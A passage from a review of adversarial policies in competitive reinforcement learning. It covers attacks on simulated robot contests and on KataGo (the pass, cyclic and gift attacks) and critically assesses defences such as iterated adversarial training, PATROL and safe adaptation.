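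A frozen victim's action probabilities follow from what it observes, so an adversary with the same observations could in principle learn to predict them without access to the victim's network. Access mainly saves the adversary from having to learn this. Casper and colleagues point out that this favours the defender in practice, because developers can always inspect their own model and an outside attacker usually can't.

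Bui and colleagues approximate this advantage without access to the victim's network. While the adversary trains, a third network, the imitator, learns to copy the victim from recordings of its play. At each step, the imitator predicts the victim's next action, and the prediction becomes part of the adversary's input. In the full version, the imitator also learns to reduce the adversary's reward, which makes it a somewhat stronger copy of the victim.

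The method also uses a different reward, the adversary's reward minus the victim's, which comes from earlier work by Guo and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of games each opponent won.

| Contest | Normal opponent | Original method | Reward difference | Reward difference and full imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 | 48 | 80 | 89 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 56 | 68 | 67 |
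| Sumo, humanoids | 7 | 22 | 36 | 72 |
| Sumo, ants | 39 | 10 | 2 | 3 |

Imitation doubled the win rate in humanoid Sumo, helped a little in Kick and Defend, and made no difference in You Shall Not Pass. Much of the improvement over the original method came from the new reward.

In a zero-sum game the new reward would change nothing, because subtracting the victim's reward would only double the adversary's own. But in Sumo each wrestler loses 1,000 points for a draw, the same as for a defeat. The new reward makes a draw worth 0 and a defeat −2,000, so the adversary has a reason to settle for a draw when it cannot win. This probably helps to explain the last row of the table, where the ant adversary with the imitator won only 3% of its games but drew another 77%.

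Another way to help the adversary is to reward it for exploring. An adversary rewarded only for winning gets no useful signal until it wins, which may take a long time against a strong victim. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) adds one of four bonuses to the adversary's reward. Depending on which is used, the adversary earns the bonus for visiting many different states, leaving the regions it has already explored, luring the victim into states that are bad for the victim, or behaving differently from its own earlier policies.

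Jiang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to write the adversary's reward function. In each round, the model wrote four reward functions, and the researchers briefly trained an adversary with each. The model then compared the training records and chose the best function as the starting point for the next four. Four rounds were enough, with 32 calls to the model in total.

In a second stage, a separate network learns to identify critical states, the moments when replacing the victim's action with a random one hurts the victim most. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner failed in 52% of games when left alone, 57% when forced to act randomly at arbitrary moments, and 79% when forced to act randomly at critical ones. The adversary then receives extra reward in these states for causing a large change in the victim's actions with a small change in what the victim observes.

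The reward written by GPT-4o raised the adversary's success rate in You Shall Not Pass from 51% to 80%, and training on critical states raised it further to 85%. In humanoid Sumo, the rate rose from 37% to 60% and then to 65%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gains to rewards tailored to each victim's weaknesses, but their Sumo reward casts doubt on this. It encourages an upright torso, steady movement, control of the ring and unbalancing the opponent, all of which are part of good sumo in general. The adversary may therefore have become a better wrestler instead of finding a flaw in one victim. Testing it against victims it had not trained on, or against a victim that cannot see it, would help show which explanation is right.

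The method also requires more access to the victim than the original. Jiang and colleagues state that the attacker cannot change the victim's actions, but finding the critical states involves overriding those actions thousands of times. An attacker would need a simulated copy of the victim to do that.

### Adversaries with limited sight and neutral bystanders

Real attackers often see only part of what is going on. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) covers three such limits: observations that fail at random, opponents that are out of range, and regions that the adversary cannot see into. The victims are a team of predators, and the adversaries are faster prey that try to avoid them. With three predators, each prey learns four policies, one each for when it can see none, one, two or all three predators, and switches policies as its view changes. Some of these situations are rare, so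 the policies share some of their training data.

Under the three limits, the predators' performance fell to between 52% and 59% of its level against simple prey that moved in a straight line until they hit something. The attack worked even when the prey could not see the predators. Recordings show that this was possible because the prey fled to the edge of the map at full speed and mostly stayed there, which is good play for faster prey against any predator. Still, the prey in *SUB-PLAY* did better than prey trained by ordinary self-play in nearly every setting, so training against these particular predators probably helped.

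Adversaries can harm victims without playing the game themselves. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neutral agents that belong to neither side, such as extra soldiers on a StarCraft II map or other cars on a simulated road. The attacker doesn't know the victims' reward and can't see the whole environment, but learns at the end of each game whether the victims succeeded. The researchers therefore built a reward from the ways victims can fail, mainly by suffering damage or being delayed. A network with memory estimates this reward at each step from what the neutral agents can see, and it is trained to make its estimates for a game add up to a total based on the final result.

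Across four StarCraft II maps and two driving tasks, the victims succeeded in 72% to 100% of games without the attack and in 0% to 28% with it. These figures don't distinguish between neutral agents misleading the victims and just getting in their way. One comparison suggests that the effect depends on what the agents learn, not just on their presence. On a map with eight soldiers a side, neutral agents trained with a conventional adversarial reward lowered the victims' win rate by about 20 percentage points, while those trained with the new reward lowered it by about 80.

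The driving results are harder to interpret because driving is partly cooperative. Gleave and colleagues observe that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in such a setting. A careful driver can't always avoid another driver determined to cause a crash, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the victim's training was flawed.

Retraining had a drawback here too. In one StarCraft II test, it raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their win rate without the attack from 95% to 35%.

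Most of these attacks are also easy to notice. A blocker lying in a heap doesn't look like a normal opponent, and *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) remarks that a still image is enough to reveal the attack. The paper studies an attacker with only partial control of the opponent, which keeps the opponent's behaviour close to normal. It proves that if the opponent's policy changes only slightly, the states that arise in the game also stay close to the usual ones. Such an attacker is less powerful but harder to detect.

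### Does it help to know the opponent's program?

All these adversaries learn about the victim by playing against it. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reading the opponent's program gives an advantage. Its 75 targets are game-playing programs written by language models, so a target's policy is ordinary code that another model can read.

The first part of the study tested whether twelve language models could reconstruct a hidden program from its behaviour. Each model watched the target play and could write opponents to provoke revealing moves. It then submitted a program, and the researchers measured how far that program's actions differed from the target's in the same situations. The models closed between 34% and 72% of the gap between a simple starting program and the target. Writing opponents helped the stronger models a little and the weaker ones hardly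 at all, since a badly designed or faulty opponent reveals nothing about the target.

In the second part, five language models each tried to write a program that would beat a fixed target, revising it over five rounds of 30 games. Each model did this with only the rules, with the rules and a reconstruction of the target's program, and with the target's true code. For all five models, average win rates were lowest with the rules alone, higher with the reconstruction and highest with the true code. The targets were the ones that models had reconstructed best, so a typical reconstruction would probably help less.

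Weaker models gained the most from having the true code. The code gave GPT-5 a clear advantage at first, but this advantage shrank over the five rounds as GPT-5 learned to win without the code. Models such as DeepSeek-v3.2 barely improved by playing, so the code remained useful to them throughout.

Rahmani and colleagues also report that the gain was larger against targets that a model had struggled to beat with the rules alone. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they calculate the gain by subtracting the win rate without the code. When that rate is low by chance, the calculated gain is too high.

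The experiment probably understates what an attacker could do with the code. The models were told to write a robust program first and warned that a sound general design would outperform "a fragile exploit". Adversarial policies are often fragile exploits that work on one opponent and would fail against a slightly different one. But the targets never changed during the contest, so a fragile exploit would have kept working.

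## Adversarial strategies against Go programs

The simulated robots that lost to adversarial policies were clumsy by human standards, so limited skill might explain their weaknesses. Go programs are a good test of this explanation because they beat the best human players. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, lost more than 97% of its games to an adversary that human amateurs can beat.

### The rules of Go

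Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty and removes its stones from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, known as eyes, is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

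A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs usually play by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which omit this step. Each player scores one point for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty point that only their stones enclose. A dead stone that nobody has captured still counts, and it prevents the opponent from scoring the empty points around it.

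Most rule sets also include a superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position.

### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu published KataGo in 2019. It learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Its neural network has two main outputs for each board position. The policy output gives a probability for every possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning.

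KataGo normally combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which examines possible continuations one position at a time:

1. Follow a line of moves from the current position through positions that the search has already examined.
2. At the first new position, run the network and store its outputs.
3. Include the new value estimate in the average for every position along the line.

In step 1, the search moves from a position x to the next position c with the highest score:

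V(c) + α · π(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c)).

Here V(c) is the average value of c for the player whose turn it is at x, π(c) is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of positions examined from that point onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with a high average value so far, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability that the search has rarely tried. After a set number of repetitions, called visits, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

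In training, the policy output learns to predict the moves that the search chose, and the value output learns to predict who won.

Most of the attacks below targeted KataGo's strongest network from 2022. Without search, it plays like a weak professional. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that it becomes superhuman above about 128 visits per move. They estimate that at 512 visits it is rated more than 600 points above the world's top player.

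### An adversary that models its victim

Like the earlier attacks on robots, Wang and colleagues' method trains an adversary against a frozen victim. The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights. The adversary's network is much smaller than the victim's (6 blocks of layers compared with 40), starts from random weights, and learns only from the adversary's own moves in its games against the victim.

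The adversary also searches before each move, but an ordinary tree search would misjudge its moves. KataGo's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense in self-play because the opponent is a copy. An adversary that did the same would predict the replies it would make itself, not the victim's. Suppose a move sets a trap that fails if the victim replies correctly, which happens 10% of the time, and wins the game otherwise. With enough visits, an ordinary search settles on the best reply and values the move at close to 0, whereas a search that draws replies from the victim's policy values it at about 0.9.

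Wang and colleagues therefore let the adversary query KataGo's policy output whenever the adversary's search reaches a position where it is KataGo's turn. This treats KataGo as if it didn't search, so it underestimates KataGo's strength when it does. Running KataGo's full search at each of those positions is more accurate, but multiplies the computation by the number of visits in KataGo's search. The simpler version was enough for the strongest adversary. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits didn't help, so its success does not depend on looking further ahead than KataGo.

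The adversary starts from random weights, so it loses almost every game at first. Wang and colleagues also trained it to predict details such as who would own each point at the end, so that it could learn even when it lost. They had it play increasingly strong victims, using networks that KataGo's developers publish from throughout KataGo's training. Once the adversary won more than half its games against one network, it moved on to a later one.

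### The pass attack

The first adversary trained against six successive networks, all playing without search. It won 99.9% of games against the last network, after training with 0.13% as much computation as was used to train KataGo.

The adversary secures one corner of the board and scatters stones around the rest, which KataGo controls. A human would consider the scattered stones dead and KataGo far ahead. KataGo then passes without capturing those stones, although it could have, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, while its scattered stones prevent KataGo from scoring much of the territory around them.

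Some observers suggested that KataGo was following human convention, since people also pass once a game is clearly decided. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and that it lost under rules it had trained on and was set to use. This answers the objection that KataGo was misconfigured. But the weakness is still narrow, because it concerns when to pass rather than how to fight, and a little search mostly removes it. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the adversary won only 15% of games when it used the model of its victim that took less compute, though the more accurate model raised this to 88%.

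A hand-written patch stopped the attack by preventing KataGo from passing until its only remaining legal moves were inside territory it could not lose. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

But the patch created a new weakness. In a seki, a local standoff where whoever moves first loses stones, passing may be the right choice. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to play into the standoff and lost by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up these positions.

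### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched KataGo, using a 28-stage curriculum. The first eleven stages used successively stronger networks without search. The rest used the strongest network and gradually increased its search from 2 to 131,072 visits.

The adversary that resulted wins in a different way:

1. It places a small group in an area where KataGo is strong.
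2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones link up into a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberty and captures a large part of the board at once.

KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which has few liberties and no escape. It doesn't, because its network misjudges the position. During most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured.

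| KataGo's visits per move | Pass patch | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

KataGo remains vulnerable even with an impractical amount of search: ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer. The adversary's 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

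These results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If both sides play each colour equally often, perfect play wins at least half the games. A program that loses 97% of its games therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

Training the cyclic adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Most of this went into running KataGo's search in the later stages. The adversary played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

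The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month, and even novices beat it. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. This non-transitive cycle includes KataGo, one of the strongest players in existence. The spinning-top picture does not rule out such a cycle when an opponent is trained to beat one particular agent.

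### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that learned by self-play. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's. A player this weak should also never beat ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

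Wins by human players are stronger evidence that the weakness is widespread. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the study, learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's game records and then used it without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. In one win, Pelrine gave the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat virtually anyone. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

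These attackers had no access to the networks of the programs they played, but they knew a general strategy and could adapt it to each game. An attacker can therefore find a weakness in an open-source program and use it against a closed one.

However, the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts Pelrine at about amateur 6 dan, comparable to an international master in chess, and warns that most readers probably couldn't carry out the attack themselves. Defending against the adversary takes much less skill than imitating it.

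### Training KataGo on cyclic positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions in which a cyclic attack was under way to start 0.08% of its self-play games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a network playing with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

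In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after it had run for longer, along with two others. They trained new adversaries against each finished network. The last column below compares the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier version it started from, with the compute used to train the victim.

| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative training cost |
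|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, continued from round nine | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
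| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, continued from round nine | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separate training | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack was new. To encourage a different strategy, Tseng and colleagues started training this adversary from an early version of the original one, which had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo would then need to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. A human can avoid the loss by not offering the stones.

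In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which makes KataGo form a bigger, elongated ring. By May 2024, KataGo had been training on cyclic positions for almost a year and a half, but the new adversary still won 56% of games against that month's network, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

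### Alternating attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried a more systematic version called iterated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, so it faced far more attacks than in KataGo's official training.

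With enough search, each defender won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on and usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. This is historical progress in Simione and Nolfi's terms, but not global progress, because continuing to train the last adversary produced one that beat the final defender in 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

An adversary trained separately from the nine rounds, with a small fraction of the defender's training compute, also learned a cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. But its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack had quickly come to work at high visit counts. The defence therefore made KataGo harder to exploit without removing the weakness.

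The defence also reduced the network's ordinary playing strength. The 2022 network that the defence started from beat the final defender in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, so finding new attacks was the bottleneck.

### Is the network design to blame?

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs whose designs are public use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that this causes the problem. To judge whether a large group is safe, the network must relay information about liberties and eyes from point to point. If the group forms a ring, the information can travel all the way round and return to where it started, where the network might count it again. The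 developer's tests fit this explanation, since the network misjudged surrounding groups that linked back to themselves but not similar groups that left a gap.

Tseng and colleagues tested the theory by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached about the level of top human players with 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

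The 467% in the table overstates the compute this attack required, because most of it went into the original adversary's training against KataGo. The additional training took about 409 days on a single V100 graphics processor, compared with 563 for the transformer itself. The transformer was relatively small and briefly trained, so although the experiment rules out convolution as the only cause of the vulnerability, convolution may still contribute to it. Tseng and colleagues also cite a study of a hybrid convolutional-transformer network that handled cyclic positions better but still misjudged some.

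### Gaps in self-play

If the design isn't the cause, self-play is the most likely remaining explanation. The two players in each game are equally strong and have the same weaknesses, so neither gains much by building a ring or attacking one. The program then learns to judge groups in a way that works in nearly all of its games but fails on rings.

KataGo's developer gave a similar explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments. Rings are rare in self-play and come in a huge number of kinds. The ring can be large or small, the group inside can be alive or dead, and the two may or may not be racing to capture each other. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn from, and those lessons don't carry over well to rings. An adversary finds one or two of the resulting flaws more or less by chance,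 and once it is winning, its training doesn't push it to find others.

This also explains why the defences kept failing against new variants. But a lack of examples cannot be the whole explanation, since the defender in the nine-round experiment played against cyclic attackers in 18% of its games. The network apparently learned each variant more or less separately, whereas a human who has understood one such attack can recognise the next. Tseng and colleagues cannot tell whether the vulnerability comes from self-play or from a more general weakness of neural networks, because every program they attacked was a neural network trained through self-play. Attacking a strong Go program trained with a method such as PSRO or DeepNash's would help distinguish the two.

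The gift attack fits the same account. According to the developer, the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the shape the adversary uses is usually harmless in real games. KataGo's network receives the superko rule as an input, but its predictions in these positions hardly change when the developer changes the rule. The network has probably learned that the shape is safe without learning the rare exception.

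Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on two positions that were identical except for one stone that broke the ring. The activations were similar in the early layers but diverged in a few channels at layer 26. Training on cyclic positions changed the same channels. This suggests where the misjudgement occurs, but not how it arises.

### Why search does not rescue the program

Search should in principle correct a network's mistakes by playing out the consequences. The writer Gwern suggested in the same discussion that the newer attacks work by delaying the disaster until it is further ahead than the program looks. KataGo's developer disagreed about the gift attack, whose consequences are only two or three moves away. The network misses them, but search finds them fairly easily because they are so close. This matches the results, as the gift attack works much less well at high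 visit counts.

A ring is harder, because many moves may separate the mistake from the capture, and the search relies on the network throughout. If the value output is equally high after every move, the formula above divides the visits roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. A saving move with a policy probability of 0.1% receives about 4 of 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits it receives about 10,000, but these help only if some of them reach positions where the network detects the danger. This is consistent with the slow decline from 97% to 72% as Wang and colleagues increased KataGo's search more than 2,000-fold.

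### Are these programs superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program cannot be superhuman if strong human players can reliably beat it. Wang and colleagues call a program superhuman if it plays better than the best humans in ordinary games. KataGo does, but strong human players can also reliably beat it, so the disagreement is partly about what "superhuman" means.

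The ratings Wang and colleagues give for KataGo come from chaining together results between programs, which assumes that strength is transitive. Their own adversary breaks that assumption. A rating can predict results against opponents who play normal Go, but it doesn't measure how a program performs in the worst case.

Tseng and colleagues propose a separate standard for the worst case, which they call human robustness. A program is human-robust if an observer who knows everything could not hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill and reliably get a much better result through that person's own judgement. KataGo fails this test because an amateur who took over at the right moment would save the ring almost every time.

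A match in July 2026 shows how strong KataGo is against normal play. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap and extra time because, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), humans can no longer compete with the best programs on equal terms. The two stones are worth about 17 points, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

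Shin lost the first game and won the next two. The 서울신문 report *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits the last win, by 11.5 points, to avoiding fights and playing for territory. This is nearly the opposite of a cyclic attack, which depends on a fight between surrounded groups. Shin, the best human player, needed a two-stone head start to win by ordinary means, whereas Pelrine, a strong amateur, had used the cyclic attack to beat an earlier KataGo bot that started nine stones ahead.

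### KataGo in 2026

KataGo is still improving. Volunteers contributed more than 95 million training games between November 2020 and July 2026, according to KataGo's training site, and the highest-rated network in July 2026 was a large one released that April. KataGo gained a transformer-based design soon afterwards. *Transformers are here*, by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the transformer network gives stronger analysis at about the same speed and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

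Nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on these newer networks, so the May 2024 result is the latest good evidence on how exploitable KataGo is. The new design alone is unlikely to have solved the problem, since the earlier transformer was also vulnerable, but two more years of training on cyclic positions may have increased the compute needed for an attack. KataGo's published ratings don't show whether the newer networks are still exploitable, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which don't use the cyclic attack.

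## Training agents that are harder to exploit

Nobody appears to have published a failed attack on KataGo's newest networks. A failed attack would prove little, because the networks may be hard to exploit or the attack may have missed a weakness. Anyone who claims that a defence works has to tell these two cases apart.

### What a failed attack shows

Timbers and colleagues train an adversary with a method they call approximate best response. It combines a neural network with a tree search like KataGo's, and the search can query the frozen victim's policy. In card games, the search also uses that policy to infer which hidden cards the victim probably holds, based on the victim's moves.

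They tested the method in a simplified version of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, against victims whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. The table shows how much of the maximum possible winnings the method found. The last column gives results for local best response, an older poker method that looks only a short way ahead and values hands using a human-written rule.

| Victim | Approximate best response | Local best response |
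|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Acts at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of a weakness that the other found almost completely. The older method did well against an opponent that always calls, which is what its rule assumes. It therefore makes sense to run several kinds of attack and report the most successful one.

An attack can also fail completely against a mediocre victim. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero for chess and attacked copies saved at different stages. The adversary learned to beat the copy from 50,000 training steps, but not those from 100,000 steps or later, and further runs gave similar results. Even with search, this AlphaZero could beat the chess program Stockfish only up to level 5, and without search it lost to level 0. Timbers and colleagues think the adversary failed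 because it started every run from random weights and never won a first game, so it had nothing to learn from. The later attack on KataGo avoided this problem by training the adversary against weaker victims first.

A fair test should therefore report at least four things:

- what the adversary could observe, and whether it could query the victim's policy or read its weights
- how much compute the adversary used, including any earlier version it started from, compared with the victim's training
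- how many runs and methods the researchers tried, and whether they report the best result or the average
- whether the same attack succeeds against a victim with a known weakness

The third item matters because the strongest attack determines an agent's worst-case performance. If each attack training run has a one-in-five chance of finding a weakness, four runs will all miss it 41% of the time. Even when one run succeeds, averaging its result with the failed runs makes the attack look much weaker than it is.

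Training can also aim to minimize an estimate of exploitability. *ApproxED* (2023) trains best responses alongside the players' policies and adjusts the policies to reduce what those responses gain. This worked better than earlier methods in several small games, including forms of rock-paper-scissors, where training often cycles. But a policy trained this way might learn to resist only the responses used in training, so it still needs testing against a new adversary.

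### PATROL and the search for a guarantee

Retraining a victim against one adversary tends to leave it vulnerable to new ones, as happened with the robot runners and KataGo. Ma and colleagues also found that retraining was insufficient for their teams of predators, and that fine-tuning and switching among several policies reduced the attacks' success only moderately.

In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) aim to train an agent to play an equilibrium strategy, which would also protect it against adversaries that nobody has trained yet. They assume a two-player zero-sum game with simultaneous moves and a smooth payoff function. The defender doesn't know what attack to expect and cannot change the game or interfere with the adversary's training.

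PATROL trains K policies for each side:

1. For each policy, find the policy on the other side that currently does best against it.
2. Train the policy against that opponent for a while by ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. Repeat these steps many times, then play all the policies against one another and keep the strongest on each side.

This method closely resembles that of Zhong and colleagues, but Guo and colleagues present a proof that doesn't require the payoff to be convex in one player's policy and concave in the other's. They define a gap as the payoff one side's best policy in the pool gets against the current opponent, minus the payoff the current policy gets against its toughest opponent in the pool. They argue that training brings the policies closer to equilibrium until this gap is zero.

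The argument has two weak points. First, a zero gap shows only that nobody in the pool can exploit the current policies. In rock-paper-scissors, the gap is zero if everyone in both pools plays rock, even though paper would beat them all. The proof assumes that K is large enough for the pool to contain true best responses, but the main experiments use a K of 2. Second, the proof derives an inequality for one small training step, then applies a similar one to the whole distance between the current policy and the equilibrium, which is valid for convex-concave payoffs but not in general. I consider PATROL a promising training method, but not a guarantee that any particular agent is hard to exploit.

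Even a valid guarantee would ensure only the game value, which can be low for one side. In You Shall Not Pass, one side's PATROL policy won 24% of its games against the other side's PATROL policy.

In seven small games with known equilibria, PATROL found the equilibrium every time, while each rival method settled on a fixed policy, equilibrium or not, in at most 5 of 14 cases (two players in each game). Guo and colleagues also trained new adversaries against PATROL and self-play policies in six larger games: the four robot contests, a simulated version of Pong, and StarCraft II. They used the method of Gleave and colleagues and a stronger one that also rewards the adversary for changing the victim's actions. The adversaries did worse against PATROL's policies than against those from self-play, though there was little difference in ant sumo. PATROL took longer to train than self-play, at 41.5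 hours instead of 24 in You Shall Not Pass and 30 instead of 18 in humanoid sumo.

Guo and colleagues also report that the new adversaries won less often, on average, than the opponent PATROL had trained alongside the victim. They take this as confirmation of the guarantee. But a best response would do at least as well as that opponent, so any adversary that does worse is not a best response. The result therefore does not show how well a better attack would do.

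The guarantee doesn't cover games with alternating turns, such as Go, or contests between teams. Guo and colleagues leave both to future work.

### Adversaries with partial control

A defence against every possible opponent may be more than a designer needs. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* considers an adversary that has only partly taken over the other player, as a hijacker might. At each step, the player follows the adversary with probability ε and its normal policy otherwise:

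π(a | s) = (1 − ε) π_normal(a | s) + ε π_adversary(a | s).

The number ε is the attack budget. An ordinary adversarial policy has a budget of 1.

In the Rush and Feint game, the best defence depends on the adversary's budget. Suppose the attacker normally rushes every time, and an adversary can make it feint with probability up to ε. A defender who always lunges then concedes a winning chance of at most 0.2 + 0.6ε. With a budget of 0.3, this is 0.38, less than the 0.467 the defender would concede by playing the equilibrium mixture. Always lunging is the best defence until ε reaches 4/9, above which the equilibrium mixture is best.

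The paper proves that if the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, an adversary with a budget of ε can change the victim's expected total reward by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². This bound is weak in long games. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, it is 20,000ε, but the total reward can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the adversary has control in less than 0.5% of steps.

The proposed defence trains the victim and the adversary together but makes the adversary learn much faster. In the exact version, the adversary computes a best response before each small update to the victim, so the victim always improves against its current worst-case opponent rather than a partly trained one. In a version that needs less compute, both sides take ordinary training steps, but the adversary's are much larger.

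The paper proves that, averaged over training, the victim's worst-case performance comes within any chosen margin δ of the best possible. The required number of steps grows only polynomially as δ shrinks and the game gets larger. The theorem applies to games with finitely many states and actions, in which the policy stores a separate probability for every action in every state, so it does not cover neural networks. It also assumes that play doesn't depend on states that are very hard to reach from the starting conditions. The version that needs less compute can also be slow, because halving δ requires making the victim's learning rate 256 times smaller and the adversary's 16 times smaller.

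In Kuhn poker, a small card game, the exact version had the lowest exploitability, and the approximate version, which needs less computation, came close when the adversary learned fast enough. The researchers then used the approximate version for sumo between simulated many-legged robots. When both sides learned at the same speed, the victim's results oscillated during training. With a faster adversary, the results settled quickly, and new adversaries did worse against the fully trained victim than against victims trained by self-play or fictitious play.

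### Adapting to one rival safely

The defences described so far fix an agent's policy before the match. An agent that meets the same rival repeatedly could do better by studying it, but specialising against one rival can make the agent easier for others to exploit.

Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, handle this by controlling what the agent believes about its rival. Before any games, the agent assumes that the rival plays an equilibrium strategy. Each recorded move then shifts this belief, as in Bayesian statistics:

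probability of a rival policy after the games ∝ its probability before × the probability that it would have made the recorded moves.

Nobody knows the equilibrium for a robot contest, so Shen and How replace it with a pool of five policies per side, which they train by pairing policies at random. They also estimate a single model of the rival instead of a full probability distribution. This model is trained with three terms: one keeps it close to the pool, one makes it imitate the rival's recorded moves, and one trains it to beat the agent. The agent trains against this model.

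In the experiments, two agents control different joints of one simulated body, either a swimmer or an ant. One tries to move the body forward and the other backward. The agent being trained adapts to a fixed rival using only ten recorded games. Meanwhile, a second rival starts as a copy of the first and keeps training to exploit the agent as it adapts.

In the table, adaptation measures performance against the fixed rival, and robustness measures performance against the rival that keeps learning. An agent that trains directly against the fixed rival scores 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness. An agent that trains only against the pool gets the opposite scores.

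| Version | Swimmer adaptation | Swimmer robustness | Ant adaptation | Ant robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without staying close to the pool | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Without imitation | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Without training the model to win | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

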